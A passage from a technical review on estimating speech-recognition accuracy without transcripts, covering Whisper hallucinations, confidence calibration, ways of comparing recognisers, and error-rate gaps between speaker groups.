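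How often Whisper produced text depended strongly on the length of the file. When 200 of the sounds were cut or joined to fixed lengths, Whisper produced text for 52% of the one-second files, 12% of the ten-second files and 62% of the 30-second files.

Published rates are hard to compare because researchers define hallucination differently. Two studies from 2026 tested the same models on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 city sounds. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) discarded output if Whisper's estimated probability of no speech exceeded 0.6, and counted any remaining text as hallucination. The rate was 12% for Whisper small and 76% for large-v3.

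In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) applied Whisper's standard rule, which discards a segment only if its no-speech probability is high and the average log probability of its tokens is low. They counted every clip that passed this filter, without checking the transcribed text. The share of clips that passed was 67% for the small model and 95% for large-v3.

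Much of the difference presumably comes from clips that Whisper marked as probably containing no speech but kept because the text's average log probability was above −1. That threshold is low, so the words in text that passes it do not necessarily have high confidence. However, Aparin and colleagues report that Whisper often hallucinates with high confidence and a low no-speech probability.

Other recent recognisers have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four on recordings of noise that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25% of the files, FunASR for 29% and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio for 36%.

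### Invented words within speech

Hallucinations also occur during speech, where they are harder to define. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people listen to 3,611 short segments of company earnings calls and compare them with transcripts from seven recognisers. The listeners marked text that had no phonetic correspondence to the audio. Under this rule, writing "card" for "cart" would be an ordinary recognition error, but adding "thank you" after the last spoken word would be a hallucination.

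All seven recognisers invented words, in 21% to 44% of segments. These rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose segments on which the recognisers disagreed. The most common invented words were short, such as "you", "thank you" and "okay". Some appeared in generally good transcripts, with a WER as low as 6%.

Whisper's own confidence signals were poor at detecting hallucinations in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026). A classifier trained on three values that Whisper large-v3 calculates for each segment (the average log probability, the no-speech probability and a measure of repetition) had an F1 of 23.6%. Large-v3 had hallucinated in 23.8% of the segments in the full collection, so flagging every segment there would give an F1 of about 38%. A different threshold might have raised the classifier's F1, but this is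 still a very weak result. A detector that used Whisper's internal states reached an F1 of 65.5% in one evaluation and 62.1% in another.

Huo and colleagues had used the same three kinds of signal to remove obvious hallucinations from their noisy recordings. Less obvious ones probably remained.

The no-speech probability works much better when the whole clip contains no speech. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, tested Whisper small on 630 clips without speech and 430 with speech. They counted output as invented if any letters remained after removing punctuation, digits and labels for sounds. Whisper produced invented text for 96% of the clips without speech. Filtering clips by a threshold on the no-speech probability cut this to 4.3%, while rejecting no more than 10% of the speech clips. They chose the threshold on the same clips, so it might work less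 well on others.

The signal can therefore help remove silent or noisy stretches of a call, but it is much less useful for detecting an extra "thank you" at the end of a spoken sentence.

### What invented text does to the average

An invented word counts as an insertion, so a calibrated score for it would be close to zero. If it gets the same score as ordinary words, mean confidence does not change. The next table starts with 1,000 output words from real speech, 50 of them wrong, and a mean confidence of 0.95. The recogniser then adds invented words during pauses.

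| Added text | Estimated share wrong | True share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 50 words scored 0.30 | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 words scored 0.95 | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 200 repeated words scored 0.99 | 4.3% | 20.8% |

In the last row, the extra errors make the transcript look more accurate. Something similar could happen when a recogniser gets stuck repeating the same words, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict.

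Long stretches without speech can cause Whisper to repeat itself or invent phrases. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added non-speech sounds before them, after them or both. They detected loops or common invented phrases in 0.3% of the resulting transcripts when the added sounds lasted one second, and in 44.5% when they lasted 30 seconds.

Removing the pauses first is an effective remedy. In a later test with new sounds, WER fell from 104.8% on the full recordings to 8.0% when a separate program, Silero VAD, detected the speech and passed only those parts to Whisper. Evaluators should check that such a program keeps quiet speech, because any words it cuts become deletions and do not lower mean confidence.

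### Likely errors by condition

The table shows how the confidence-implied error rate is likely to differ from the true error rate in each condition.

| Condition | Error in the estimate | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | Usually too low, but recordings are mostly in the right order | Fairly strong: nine recognisers on 90 recordings |
| Moderate noise (−5 dB or better) | About four points at most, in an unknown direction | Limited: one Whisper model and one artificial noise |
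| Heavy noise (below −10 dB) | Too low, by up to 24 points | Limited: a clear trend in the same test, after removal of obvious hallucinations |
| Unfamiliar audio | Probably too low, by up to 19 points with a trained estimator and 24 with raw probabilities | Limited: one recogniser and one change of audio, with the direction inferred |
| Emotional speech and short utterances | Too low, with differences between groups understated | Moderate: two recognisers on one collection |
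| Pauses and other audio without speech | Too low if invented words score highly | Strong that recognisers invent text, but weak on the average score of the invented words |

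## Comparing recognition systems without transcripts

The recogniser with the higher mean confidence is often not the more accurate one, because different recognisers' scores are on different scales. With a little labelled audio, an evaluator can sometimes put the scores on a common scale. Other methods do not use confidence. They either compare recognisers by how often they agree with another recogniser, or use a separately trained model to predict WER. All of these methods can rank a less accurate recogniser higher, especially when several recognisers make the same mistakes.

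### Nine recognisers on the same recordings

The 90 recordings used by Kuhn and colleagues allow a direct comparison. The last column is WER minus the confidence-implied error rate, in percentage points.

| Recogniser | WER | Mean confidence | Confidence-implied error rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 1% | +4 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 8% | −2 |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 2% | +6 |
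| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 5% | +3 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 6% | +2 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | 6% | +6 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | 2% | +11 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 13% | +2 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 6% | +18 |

Across the nine recognisers, the rank correlation between WER and the confidence-implied error rate is about 0.37, calculated from these rounded figures. This is not significantly different from zero, since with so few recognisers the correlation would need to be at least about 0.70. Within single recognisers, the corresponding correlations across recordings ranged from 0.42 to 0.88.

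Of the 36 possible pairs of recognisers, 29 differ in both rounded confidence and rounded WER. In 19 of those, the recogniser with the higher confidence has the lower WER. Eight of the 19 include Speechmatics, which has the highest confidence and the lowest WER. Without Speechmatics, the more confident recogniser has the lower WER in 11 pairs and the higher WER in 10, which is close to chance. Leaving out AssemblyAI instead changes the split to 17 and 4, so nine recognisers are too few to show how often the more confident recogniser has the lower WER.

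The table shows how much the systems' confidence scales differ. Whisper, Deepgram and Google all have a mean confidence of 0.94, but their word error rates (WER) are 8%, 12% and 24%. The difference between WER and the confidence-implied error rate varies by 20 points across systems, about as much as WER itself. Deletions explain only part of this, since they averaged about two per 100 word pairs.

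A recogniser's ranking can also change with the audio. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) ran ten recognisers on 1,000 English recordings from Common Voice. Google's WER was 11.1%, the same as Amazon's, although it had been three times as high on the earlier recordings. For IBM, the correlation between word confidence and correctness was 0.107, the lowest of the nine recognisers with word scores, whereas on the earlier recordings it had been 0.515, the second highest. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a published table to convert one recogniser's scores to another's scale.

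### Putting scores on a common scale

Confidence can help choose between recognisers if the evaluator computes it the same way for each one and then corrects for the remaining differences in scale. Gitman and colleagues did this to choose a recogniser for each recording from a set built for different languages or accents.

They used the same entropy-based score for all the recognisers. They then took 100 utterances from each dataset and fitted a logistic regression to predict which recogniser suited a recording. For two recognisers with scores c₁ and c₂, the resulting rule is to choose the first if

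a × c₁ + b × c₂ > t,

where the regression sets a, b and t.

Suppose the first recogniser's confidence averages 0.97 on recordings that suit it and 0.93 on recordings that suit the second, while the second's averages 0.85 on recordings that suit it and 0.70 on recordings that suit the first. Picking the recogniser with the higher raw confidence would always select the first. If c₁ and c₂ are the two recognisers' confidences on a recording, a rule that selects the first only when 3c₁ − c₂ > 2.07 picks the better-suited recogniser for typical recordings of both kinds. The left side is 2.21 for a typical recording that suits the first and 1.94 for one that suits the second.

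In one test, Gitman and colleagues combined a general English recogniser with a copy adapted to CORAAL, a collection of African American speech. The table shows the word error rates (WER).

| | LibriSpeech, other | VoxPopuli | CORAAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General recogniser | 3.7% | 6.4% | 31.2% |
| Adapted recogniser | 5.3% | 10.5% | 8.3% |
| Selected by confidence | 3.8% | 6.6% | 8.7% |

Selection by confidence performed nearly as well as the better recogniser on all three sets. It works less well on short recordings. In a test with five languages, it picked the right recogniser for 99.6% of full recordings but only 90.6% of three-second clips.

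The conditions were favourable because each recogniser was clearly better on its own kind of speech. The training labels recorded which recogniser was meant for each dataset, not which made fewer errors on each recording. Gitman and colleagues note that their score may not be well calibrated because they tuned it to select recognisers, so it does not give an error rate.

A company choosing between two general-purpose recognisers could transcribe a sample of its archived calls and compare how many errors each recogniser makes on it. The company could also use the sample to recalibrate both recognisers' confidence scores, but comparing mean confidence would mainly help with parts of the archive that the sample barely covers, such as calls from a particular week.

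Another solution is to score every transcript with the same outside model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Read What You Hear*, use a text-to-speech model, which normally turns text into sound. They split a recording into short speech tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T and calculate how improbable the model finds them, given a transcript x:

READ = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A lower total means the transcript fits the sound better. Totals for different transcripts of the same recording are comparable because the speech tokens are the same, even if a recogniser's own confidence is inflated.

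On telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection, four recognisers had error rates of 5.2%, 12.6%, 12.8% and 14.5%. Choosing the transcript with the lowest READ for each utterance gave an error rate of 5.2%, almost exactly that of the best recogniser. On company earnings calls, the same method gave 3.1%, slightly worse than the best recogniser's 2.8%. When choosing transcripts, Li, Wang and colleagues slightly favoured the recogniser with the lowest average READ on each test set. They did this because READ measures only how well the text fits the sound, so it is unlikely to separate words that sound alike, such as "their" and "there".

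### Word difference rate

Recognisers can also be compared by how closely they match a stronger system. Strope, Beeferman and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised Testing Strategies for ASR*, used this approach for versions of Google's recogniser. It had an acoustic model, which estimated how well possible words fitted the sound, and a separate language model, which estimated how likely each sequence of words was. They compared acoustic models in five steps:

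1. Take a few hundred thousand recordings from one day of live use, and treat the live recogniser's output as the reference transcript.
2. Combine each candidate acoustic model with the same weak language model, which knows only how common each word is.
3. Transcribe the recordings again with each combination.
4. Count the differences from the live output in the same way as for WER. The result is the word difference rate (WDR).
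5. Prefer the acoustic model with the lowest WDR.

The live output contains errors, but it should be more accurate than the new transcripts because the live system has a much better language model. An acoustic model that produces transcripts closer to the live output without using that language model is probably more accurate.

The weak language model is essential because, if the candidates used the live language model, the live acoustic model would reproduce its own output exactly and have a WDR of zero. A better acoustic model would then appear worse every time it corrected a mistake.

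To compare language models, Strope and colleagues combined each one with the same weak acoustic model, which had about a tenth of the usual number of parameters.

The method was checked against human transcripts of other recordings. The table shows results for acoustic models of five sizes. Size is measured by the number of Gaussians, the simple probability curves the models were built from. "Dictation" includes short messages to other people.

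| Gaussians | Voice search, WER | Voice search, WDR | Dictation, WER | Dictation, WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16.0% | 36.0% | 14.5% | 24.8% |
| 200,000 | 15.3% | 34.4% | 13.6% | 22.8% |
| 340,000 | 14.6% | 33.9% | 13.4% | 22.7% |
| 500,000 | 14.3% | 33.3% | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.9% | 33.0% | 12.9% | 21.8% |

WDR and WER ranked the models in the same order on both tasks. The correlations between them ranged from 0.98 to 0.99 across the tests of acoustic and language models.

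WDR is useful only for ranking systems. For the largest model, WDR was 33.0% on voice searches, while WER was 13.9%. Changes in WDR also don't convert to changes in WER at a fixed rate. From the smallest model to the largest, WDR fell by 3.0 points on both tasks, but WER fell by 2.1 points on voice searches and 1.6 on dictation.

The high correlations come from closely related models that differed mainly in size. The recordings all had above-median confidence, so the test provides little evidence about difficult audio. Strope and colleagues warn that adding information from the strong language model to an acoustic model would invalidate the test, because the acoustic model could then match the live output without recognising sounds any better. The method also requires control over both the acoustic model and the language model, which a customer comparing two hosted services does not have.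 Many current recognisers are single networks with no separate parts to exchange.

WDR can still reveal changes that don't show up on an old test set. With an updated language model, WER on older transcribed searches stayed at 14.6%, but WDR on recent searches fell from 30.0% to 28.6%. Strope and colleagues attribute the drop to a better match between the model and recent searches. That is plausible, but confirming it would require transcripts of those searches.

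### A paired test with a third recogniser

A third recogniser can act as the reference for comparing two others. Raj, Singh and Baker developed statistical tests for this comparison in *A paired test for recognizer selection with untranscribed data* (2011). The evaluator does not need to know the third recogniser's accuracy, which only has to be better than chance if there are enough recordings.

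Paired tests normally use transcribed speech. Marcus (1989), in *Significance tests for comparing speech recognizer performance using small test sets*, credits Gillick and Cox with proposing McNemar's test for recognisers. This test ignores items that both recognisers get right or both get wrong. If only the first is right on 60 items and only the second is right on 40, the test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven.

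Without transcripts, the evaluator can count how often the third recogniser agrees with only one of the other two. A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose only the first recogniser is right on b words and only the second is right on c words. On each of these words, the third recogniser gives the correct word with probability q and repeats the wrong one with probability r. The expected numbers of agreements are

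first recogniser: bq + cr
second recogniser: cq + br
difference: (b − c)(q − r).

If q is greater than r, the more accurate recogniser is expected to get more agreements.

Suppose two recognisers disagree on 100 words, with the first right on 60 and the second right on 40. If a third recogniser agrees with the correct one 60% of the time and with the incorrect one 20% of the time, it agrees with the first on 44 words and with the second on 36. The first recogniser's lead shrinks from 20 words to 8. The evaluator would need about five times as many disputed words to be as sure of the result as with correct transcripts, but extra untranscribed speech is usually cheap.

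*Likelihood-Based Semi-Supervised Model Selection with Applications to Speech Processing* describes a related method that compares competing models using labels the models produce themselves. Because some labels will be wrong, the method uses a test that limits how much any one item can affect the result.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement among recognisers, or concordance, can also provide an estimate of the error rate, as Laska, Chimehi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reference-Free Estimation of Speech Recognition Error Rates via Cross-Model Concordance*. In a simple case, three recognisers are enough. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of words that they get right. If their errors are independent and two wrong words never match, the first two recognisers agree on a share a₁₂ = p₁p₂ of the words. Combining the three pairs gives

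p₁ = √(a₁₂ × a₁₃ / a₂₃).

For example, agreement rates of a₁₂ = 0.855, a₁₃ = 0.760 and a₂₃ = 0.720 give accuracies of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80.

Strope and colleagues used similar reasoning to check human transcribers. They had people transcribe 200,000 voice searches twice, and the two versions agreed for half of them. If the transcribers' errors were independent, each version was right about 71% of the time, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.50.

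With more recognisers, an evaluator can build a consensus transcript by taking the most common word at each position. Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) did this in *From Black Box to Glass Box*, using eight recognisers and about eight hours of medical teaching recordings. They compared each recogniser with a consensus of the other seven so that its own output could not improve its result. At least seven of the eight recognisers agreed at 72.1% of the 76,398 token positions, and at most three agreed at 2.5%.

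Karbalaie and colleagues suggest using low agreement to choose passages for human review. They have not established how accurate the transcripts of those passages are, so the results do not show how well agreement measures errors.

Disagreement between transcripts may be no better than model confidence at finding wrong words. *Pisets* (2026) compared Whisper large-v3's transcripts with those of another recogniser, and with its own transcripts of slowed-down audio. Neither comparison was consistently better than Whisper's token scores at finding errors, although the test set was small.

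### When recognisers make the same mistakes

Recognisers can agree because they are all correct or because they made the same mistake. Suppose three recognisers, A, B and C, transcribe the same 1,000 words. B and C come from the same developer and make the same errors on 80 words, mostly product names missing from their training data. Otherwise, no two recognisers get the same word wrong.

| | A | B | C |
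|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors common to B and C | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| **True error rate** | **6%** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Words that differ from the majority | 140 | 20 | 20 |
| **Apparent error rate** | **14%** | **2%** | **2%** |

Recogniser A is the most accurate but appears to be by far the worst, because whenever B and C make the same mistake, the majority is wrong and A's correct word counts as an error. The formula for three recognisers also gives error rates of about 14%, 2% and 2% for A, B and C.

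A paired test of A and B with C as the reference would fail too. C's output would match B's on 140 of the 160 disputed words, although A is right on 100 of them. The test would therefore favor B, and testing more calls would only make the evaluator more certain of that wrong result.

Majority voting can also do worse than the best single recogniser on real recordings. Li, Wang and colleagues combined the four recognisers from the Switchboard test with ROVER, a program that merges transcripts by voting. The merged transcripts had a WER of 10.4%, twice that of the best recogniser, presumably because the weaker ones often outvoted it. Voting beat the best recogniser on three of eight test sets and did worse on five.

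Even human transcripts can contain a recogniser's mistakes. Google's transcribers usually started from the live recogniser's output, because correcting text was easier than typing it, and they sometimes accepted its errors. Those errors were then scored as correct, and a new version that recognised the words correctly was marked wrong. Strope and colleagues describe an update meant to suit new recordings that increased the measured error rate on them but reduced it on an older test, whose transcribers had started from an earlier recogniser's output. The team later gave transcribers deliberately weaker starting text to avoid favouring its best systems.

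An evaluator can repeat a comparison with a reference recogniser from a different developer. If the ranking changes, at least one of the references is misleading. If the ranking stays the same, the evidence for it is stronger, but all the recognisers may still misspell the same product names.

### Trained error-rate predictors

A WER predictor is a model trained on transcribed speech to estimate the error rate of new transcripts. It can work even when the recognisers' confidence scores are on different scales, and it can learn to account for deletions.

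An early example is e-WER, which Ali and Renals (2018) introduced in *Word Error Rate Estimation for Speech Recognition*. It used the main recogniser's text and internal state, along with the output of a second recogniser that worked with letters instead of whole words. *Word Error Rate Estimation Without ASR Output* (2020) explains that disagreements between the two were expected to reveal patterns of errors.

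The predictor estimated the number of errors and the number of spoken words separately. An evaluator can therefore total each estimate over an archive and divide total errors by total words, as when calculating WER. In tests on 1,400 sentences from Arabic broadcasts, the root mean square difference between estimated and actual WER was 16.9 percentage points.

A predictor can become too closely matched to one recogniser. In *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation*, Park, Chen and Hain (2024) trained one predictor on the output of each of five recognisers. The predictor trained on Whisper's transcripts of recorded talks had a typical error of 9.3 points on Whisper's transcripts of other talks, but 18.8 points on transcripts from an older type of recogniser. A company using it to compare those two recognisers could mistake the predictor's errors for a difference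 in accuracy.

Park and colleagues trained a predictor on artificial mistakes instead of the output of a particular recogniser. They took correct transcripts and deleted some words, inserted others and replaced some with words that sound similar, such as "brief" for "grief". The table shows typical errors, in percentage points, on kinds of audio not in the training data.

| Audio | Average WER | Best predictor trained on one recogniser | Predictor trained on artificial mistakes |
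|---|---|---|---|
| Business meetings | 41% | 32.9 | 28.2 |
| Telephone conversations | 44% | 32.1 | 26.5 |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 11% | 11.6 | 21.8 |

The artificial mistakes helped on the two difficult sets but not on the newspaper recordings. One reason was the wide range of error rates in the training transcripts, from 10% to 100%. When Park and colleagues used only rates from 2% to 20%, the typical estimation error on the newspaper recordings fell to 10.9 points. With rates from 82% to 100%, it rose to 45.9. An evaluator therefore needs a rough idea of the error rate in advance to choose good training data.

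Other researchers have found that predictors become less accurate on new audio. *ReFESS-QI* (2025) tested them on speech that a program had separated from overlapping voices. The correlation between predicted and actual WER fell from 0.75 on one collection to 0.41 on another for an existing predictor, and from 0.78 to 0.55 for one of the paper's own predictors.

The drop on new audio is smaller when predictors only sort transcripts into broad classes. In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026), a predictor of the type used by Park and colleagues sorted transcripts into four levels of reliability. Its accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points on new audio, compared with 3.1 points for a predictor that used the audio-processing part of a large language model.

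Some newer predictors estimate more than the word error rate (WER). *WAV2LEV*, by Donnelly, Shi and Penn (2026), estimates the sequence of word edits, from which WER can be calculated.

### A test with 41 recognisers

*On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (Waheed, Atwany and colleagues, 2025) tests a predictor on 41 recognisers and 14 English datasets. The predictor uses two measurements. The first is the WER of a recogniser's transcript, measured against the output of a strong second recogniser. The second is the similarity between the recording and the transcript after a model called SONAR converts both into lists of numbers.

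A regression model then turns these measurements into an estimated number of wrong words. Waheed and colleagues trained a separate regression for each recogniser on transcribed speech from standard test sets. They divided the estimated number of errors by the length of the human transcript to get an error rate. A company without transcripts would have to estimate this length too, perhaps from the second recogniser's output.

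On the four datasets not used to train the regressions, the predicted WER was within ten percentage points of the actual WER for 158 of the 164 combinations of recogniser and dataset. The other six differences were larger, although the paper describes all the differences as single-digit. For NVIDIA's Canary 1B on accented speeches from the European Parliament, the predicted WER was 12.1% and the actual WER was 23.2%. For SpeechLLM 1.5B on the same speeches, the figures were 59.3% and 157.0%.

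The predictions were a poor guide to which recogniser was best. For each dataset, the next table shows the recogniser with the lowest predicted WER and the one that was actually best.

| Dataset | Lowest predicted WER | Its predicted WER | Its actual WER | Actual best | Actual WER of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy audiobooks | Whisper large-v3 | 5.9% | 4.6% | Parakeet TDT 1.1B | 3.4% |
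| Medical consultations | Whisper large-v3 | 12.0% | 18.7% | Parakeet TDT 1.1B | 13.5% |
| Air traffic control | Canary 1B | 35.5% | 30.4% | Parakeet RNNT 1.1B | 27.3% |
| Accented speeches | Parakeet TDT 1.1B | 10.2% | 17.9% | Distil-Whisper small | 14.6% |

The recogniser with the lowest predicted WER was not the most accurate on any of the four datasets. On the medical consultations, its actual WER was 18.7%, while another recogniser's was 13.5%. The predictions did identify the worst recogniser on all four datasets, so they are more useful for rejecting poor recognisers than for choosing between good ones.

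On the medical consultations, the predicted WER was three to seven points too low for all ten versions of Whisper and Distil-Whisper. It was about two or three points too high for all the recognisers in another large group, which were based on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec. This could be because Whisper and the second recogniser make some of the same mistakes, though other differences between the groups might explain it.

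The second recogniser, used as a reference, provides most of the information. Waheed and colleagues trained one predictor on a single recogniser's output and tested it on the output of a similar recogniser, using the four new datasets. On average, the estimated number of wrong words in an utterance was off by 1.07. Without the second recogniser, the average error rose to 3.33 words. Removing the similarity score instead made almost no difference. Using five strong recognisers as references reduced the error to 0.95, and adding more did not help.

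The method was also less accurate when the second recogniser was worse. In a related test, the average error was 1.40 words when the second recogniser had an average WER of 17.8%, and 2.09 words when its WER was 51.0%. With the weaker recogniser, the method was no better than e-WER3, an older predictor whose average error was also about 2.1 words. The method therefore works best when the company has access to a recogniser that is already accurate on its calls. If the company can afford to run that recogniser on the whole archive, it might use it to transcribe the calls.

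## Comparing groups of speakers without transcripts

A difference in mean confidence between two groups of speakers is weak evidence of a difference in accuracy, even when the same recogniser transcribes both, because its confidence scores may overstate accuracy more for one group than for the other. Researchers have published almost no measurements of how calibration varies with accent, dialect, age or speech disorder, so an evaluator needs some reference transcripts from each group to check whether this is happening.

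### How miscalibration changes the gap

The equation for comparing two recognisers also applies to two groups of speakers. With C for mean confidence, A for the share of output words that are correct and G for the signed calibration gap,

C₁ − C₂ = (A₁ − A₂) + (G₁ − G₂).

The confidence gap equals the accuracy gap only if G is the same for both groups. Here are three invented cases:

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gaps | True gap | Confidence gap |
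|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gap | 0.95 and 0.88 | 0.96 and 0.94 | +0.01 and +0.06 | 7 points | 2 points |
| False gap | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.94 and 0.90 | +0.02 and −0.02 | 0 points | 4 points |
| Equal overconfidence | 0.95 and 0.88 | 0.99 and 0.92 | +0.04 and +0.04 | 7 points | 7 points |

In the first case, mean confidence shows only two points of a seven-point gap. In the second, it shows a gap that does not exist. In the third, overall overconfidence is highest, but mean confidence gives the right answer. More untranscribed calls would not help in the first two cases, because they would reduce chance variation but leave G unchanged.

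These mistakes can occur even when confidence is well calibrated over the whole archive. Suppose 90% of the words come from one group, whose mean confidence is 0.5 points too low, and 10% from another, whose mean confidence is 4.5 points too high. The two errors cancel in the overall average but distort the gap between the groups by five points.

Without transcripts, the evaluator can only work out how large a difference in calibration would overturn the result. If G could differ by up to three points between the groups, and one group's confidence is two points higher, that group's accuracy could be anywhere from five points higher to one point lower.

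Deletions can hide a difference in WER between groups even when the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 92% of the output words are correct for both groups and there are no insertions, but the recogniser skips one word per 100 output words for the first group and five for the second. WER is then 8.9% for the first group and 12.4% for the second, although mean confidence is the same for both.

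### How large the gaps are

Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found an average WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across five leading recognisers, according to *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021). In *Decoding disparities* (2024), Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues studied home-care patients talking with nurses. Amazon's general transcription service had a median WER of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

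Gaps are often smaller with newer recognisers. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on Fair-Speech, a collection from Meta in which speakers of US English read the same set of sentences. The table shows WER for six of them.

| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 |
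| Whisper small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 |
| Granite Speech 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 |

All nine models made the most errors for Black speakers. Apart from wav2vec 2.0, an older design, the gaps between Black and white speakers ranged from 0.8 to 8.1 points. A five-point difference in calibration, like the one in the first invented case, would mostly or completely hide many of these gaps.

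Mean confidence may also miss some kinds of error. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 19.0% for Indian accents and 7.5% for US accents on Common Voice recordings. Insertions account for nearly nine points of that difference, and 43% of the words inserted for Indian accents were in repetition loops. The study did not measure confidence, but if the inserted words had confidence as high as the other words, mean confidence would not reflect those nine points. The evaluator also cannot assume that a gap from a published test will hold for other recordings, since the same model's WER for Indian English was only 11.9% on the role-played calls of Beck and colleagues.

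Some groups have much higher error rates than others. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that WER often exceeds 30% for people with moderate dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, and 60% for severe cases. In *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured a WER of 37.8% for Whisper large-v2 on Dutch children's dialogue. Mean confidence might reveal gaps this large, but it could greatly understate them if the recogniser is more overconfident on difficult speech.

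### Evidence on calibration by group

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, shows the lack of direct evidence. Its section on calibration describes differences between groups in recognising speakers' identities, detecting voice disorders, and predicting depression and anxiety, but cites no measurements for speech recognition.

The closest large comparison is between languages. In *Beyond WER*, Liang, Ballier and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v2 on about ten minutes of speech in each of 20 languages. Whisper's training data for these languages ranged from 13,344 hours of German to 21 hours of Basque. Languages with more training hours tended to have lower WER and higher mean token probability, so confidence was generally higher where WER was lower.

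Confidence may not have changed as much as accuracy. Liang and colleagues compared confidence and WER separately with training hours, but did not compare confidence with the share of tokens that were correct. If accuracy fell from 95% to 70% between two languages while mean confidence fell only from 0.95 to 0.85, both would still be lower for the language with fewer training hours, but the drop in confidence would be less than half the drop in accuracy.

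The study also excluded languages with a WER above 60%, so it did not test confidence where recognition was worst. In early trials on languages such as Uzbek, Swahili and Danish, Whisper often misidentified the language or used nonstandard spelling. Fluent text in the wrong language might still have high token probabilities. Even with the correct language specified, Whisper transcribed "Silahlar", the start of a Turkish sentence about weapons, as the greeting "Selamun Aleykum".

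The rule for combining token scores also matters more when comparing languages, because a recogniser may split words into more tokens in some languages than in others. If the evaluator multiplies the token scores within each word, two languages could differ in mean word confidence even with identical token scores.

The closest evidence on age comes from *Utterance-level neural confidence measure for end-to-end children speech recognition* (2021), which tests a confidence module built for a children's speech recogniser on transcripts from a recogniser trained on adult speech. If only utterances above a confidence threshold are kept, the error rate should fall as the threshold rises. On some of the children's speech, the error rate instead jumped at high thresholds, so some of the transcripts with the highest confidence scores were poor. But the module was built for a different recogniser,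 so the test cannot separate the effect of the speakers' age from the effect of changing recognisers.

Lathouwers and colleagues warn that confidence may be unreliable for children because their speech is often noisy or ambiguous. For Dutch dialogue, they instead kept a transcript only if two versions of Whisper produced the same text and a language model flagged nothing odd in it. This kept 40.5% of utterances, of which 2.6% contained errors, compared with 52.6% of all the transcripts from Whisper large-v2. The method is good at finding reliable transcripts, but it does not estimate the error rate of the rest, so it cannot measure how error rates differ between children and adults.

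Confidence models can also help find difficult groups when nobody has recorded the speakers' age or accent. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging confidence models for identifying challenging data subgroups in speech models*, trained a model to predict whether a LibriSpeech transcript contained any errors. They then retrained it to recognise the subgroups with the highest error rates, using demographic data only for training. Its average F1 across classes was 83% with two difficult subgroups and 50% with five. The model does not estimate how many more errors a subgroup has.

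Speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings are of the same person, provides a clearer example of calibration varying with accent. In *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*, Estevez and Ferrer (2022) tested 159 men speaking English with nine national accents. The ability to tell speakers apart was fairly stable across accents, but calibration was much worse for French, Italian, Spanish and Indian accents, which were rare in the training data. Giving nationalities equal weight in training nearly eliminated the calibration error in most cases. But when they left Indian speakers out of the balanced training data, results for Indian accents were as poor as without balancing.

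If word confidence behaves like speaker verification scores, a high AUC for every accent would not make mean confidence comparable across accents, and a correction fitted on some accents could fail on others. The problem may be much larger or smaller for speech recognisers, because verification scores measure how alike two voices are, whereas word confidence also depends on the wording.

### Other differences between the groups

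Recordings of two groups may differ in equipment, background noise, topic and utterance length. Any of these can affect both accuracy and calibration, and an evaluator may mistake the resulting difference for an effect of accent or age.

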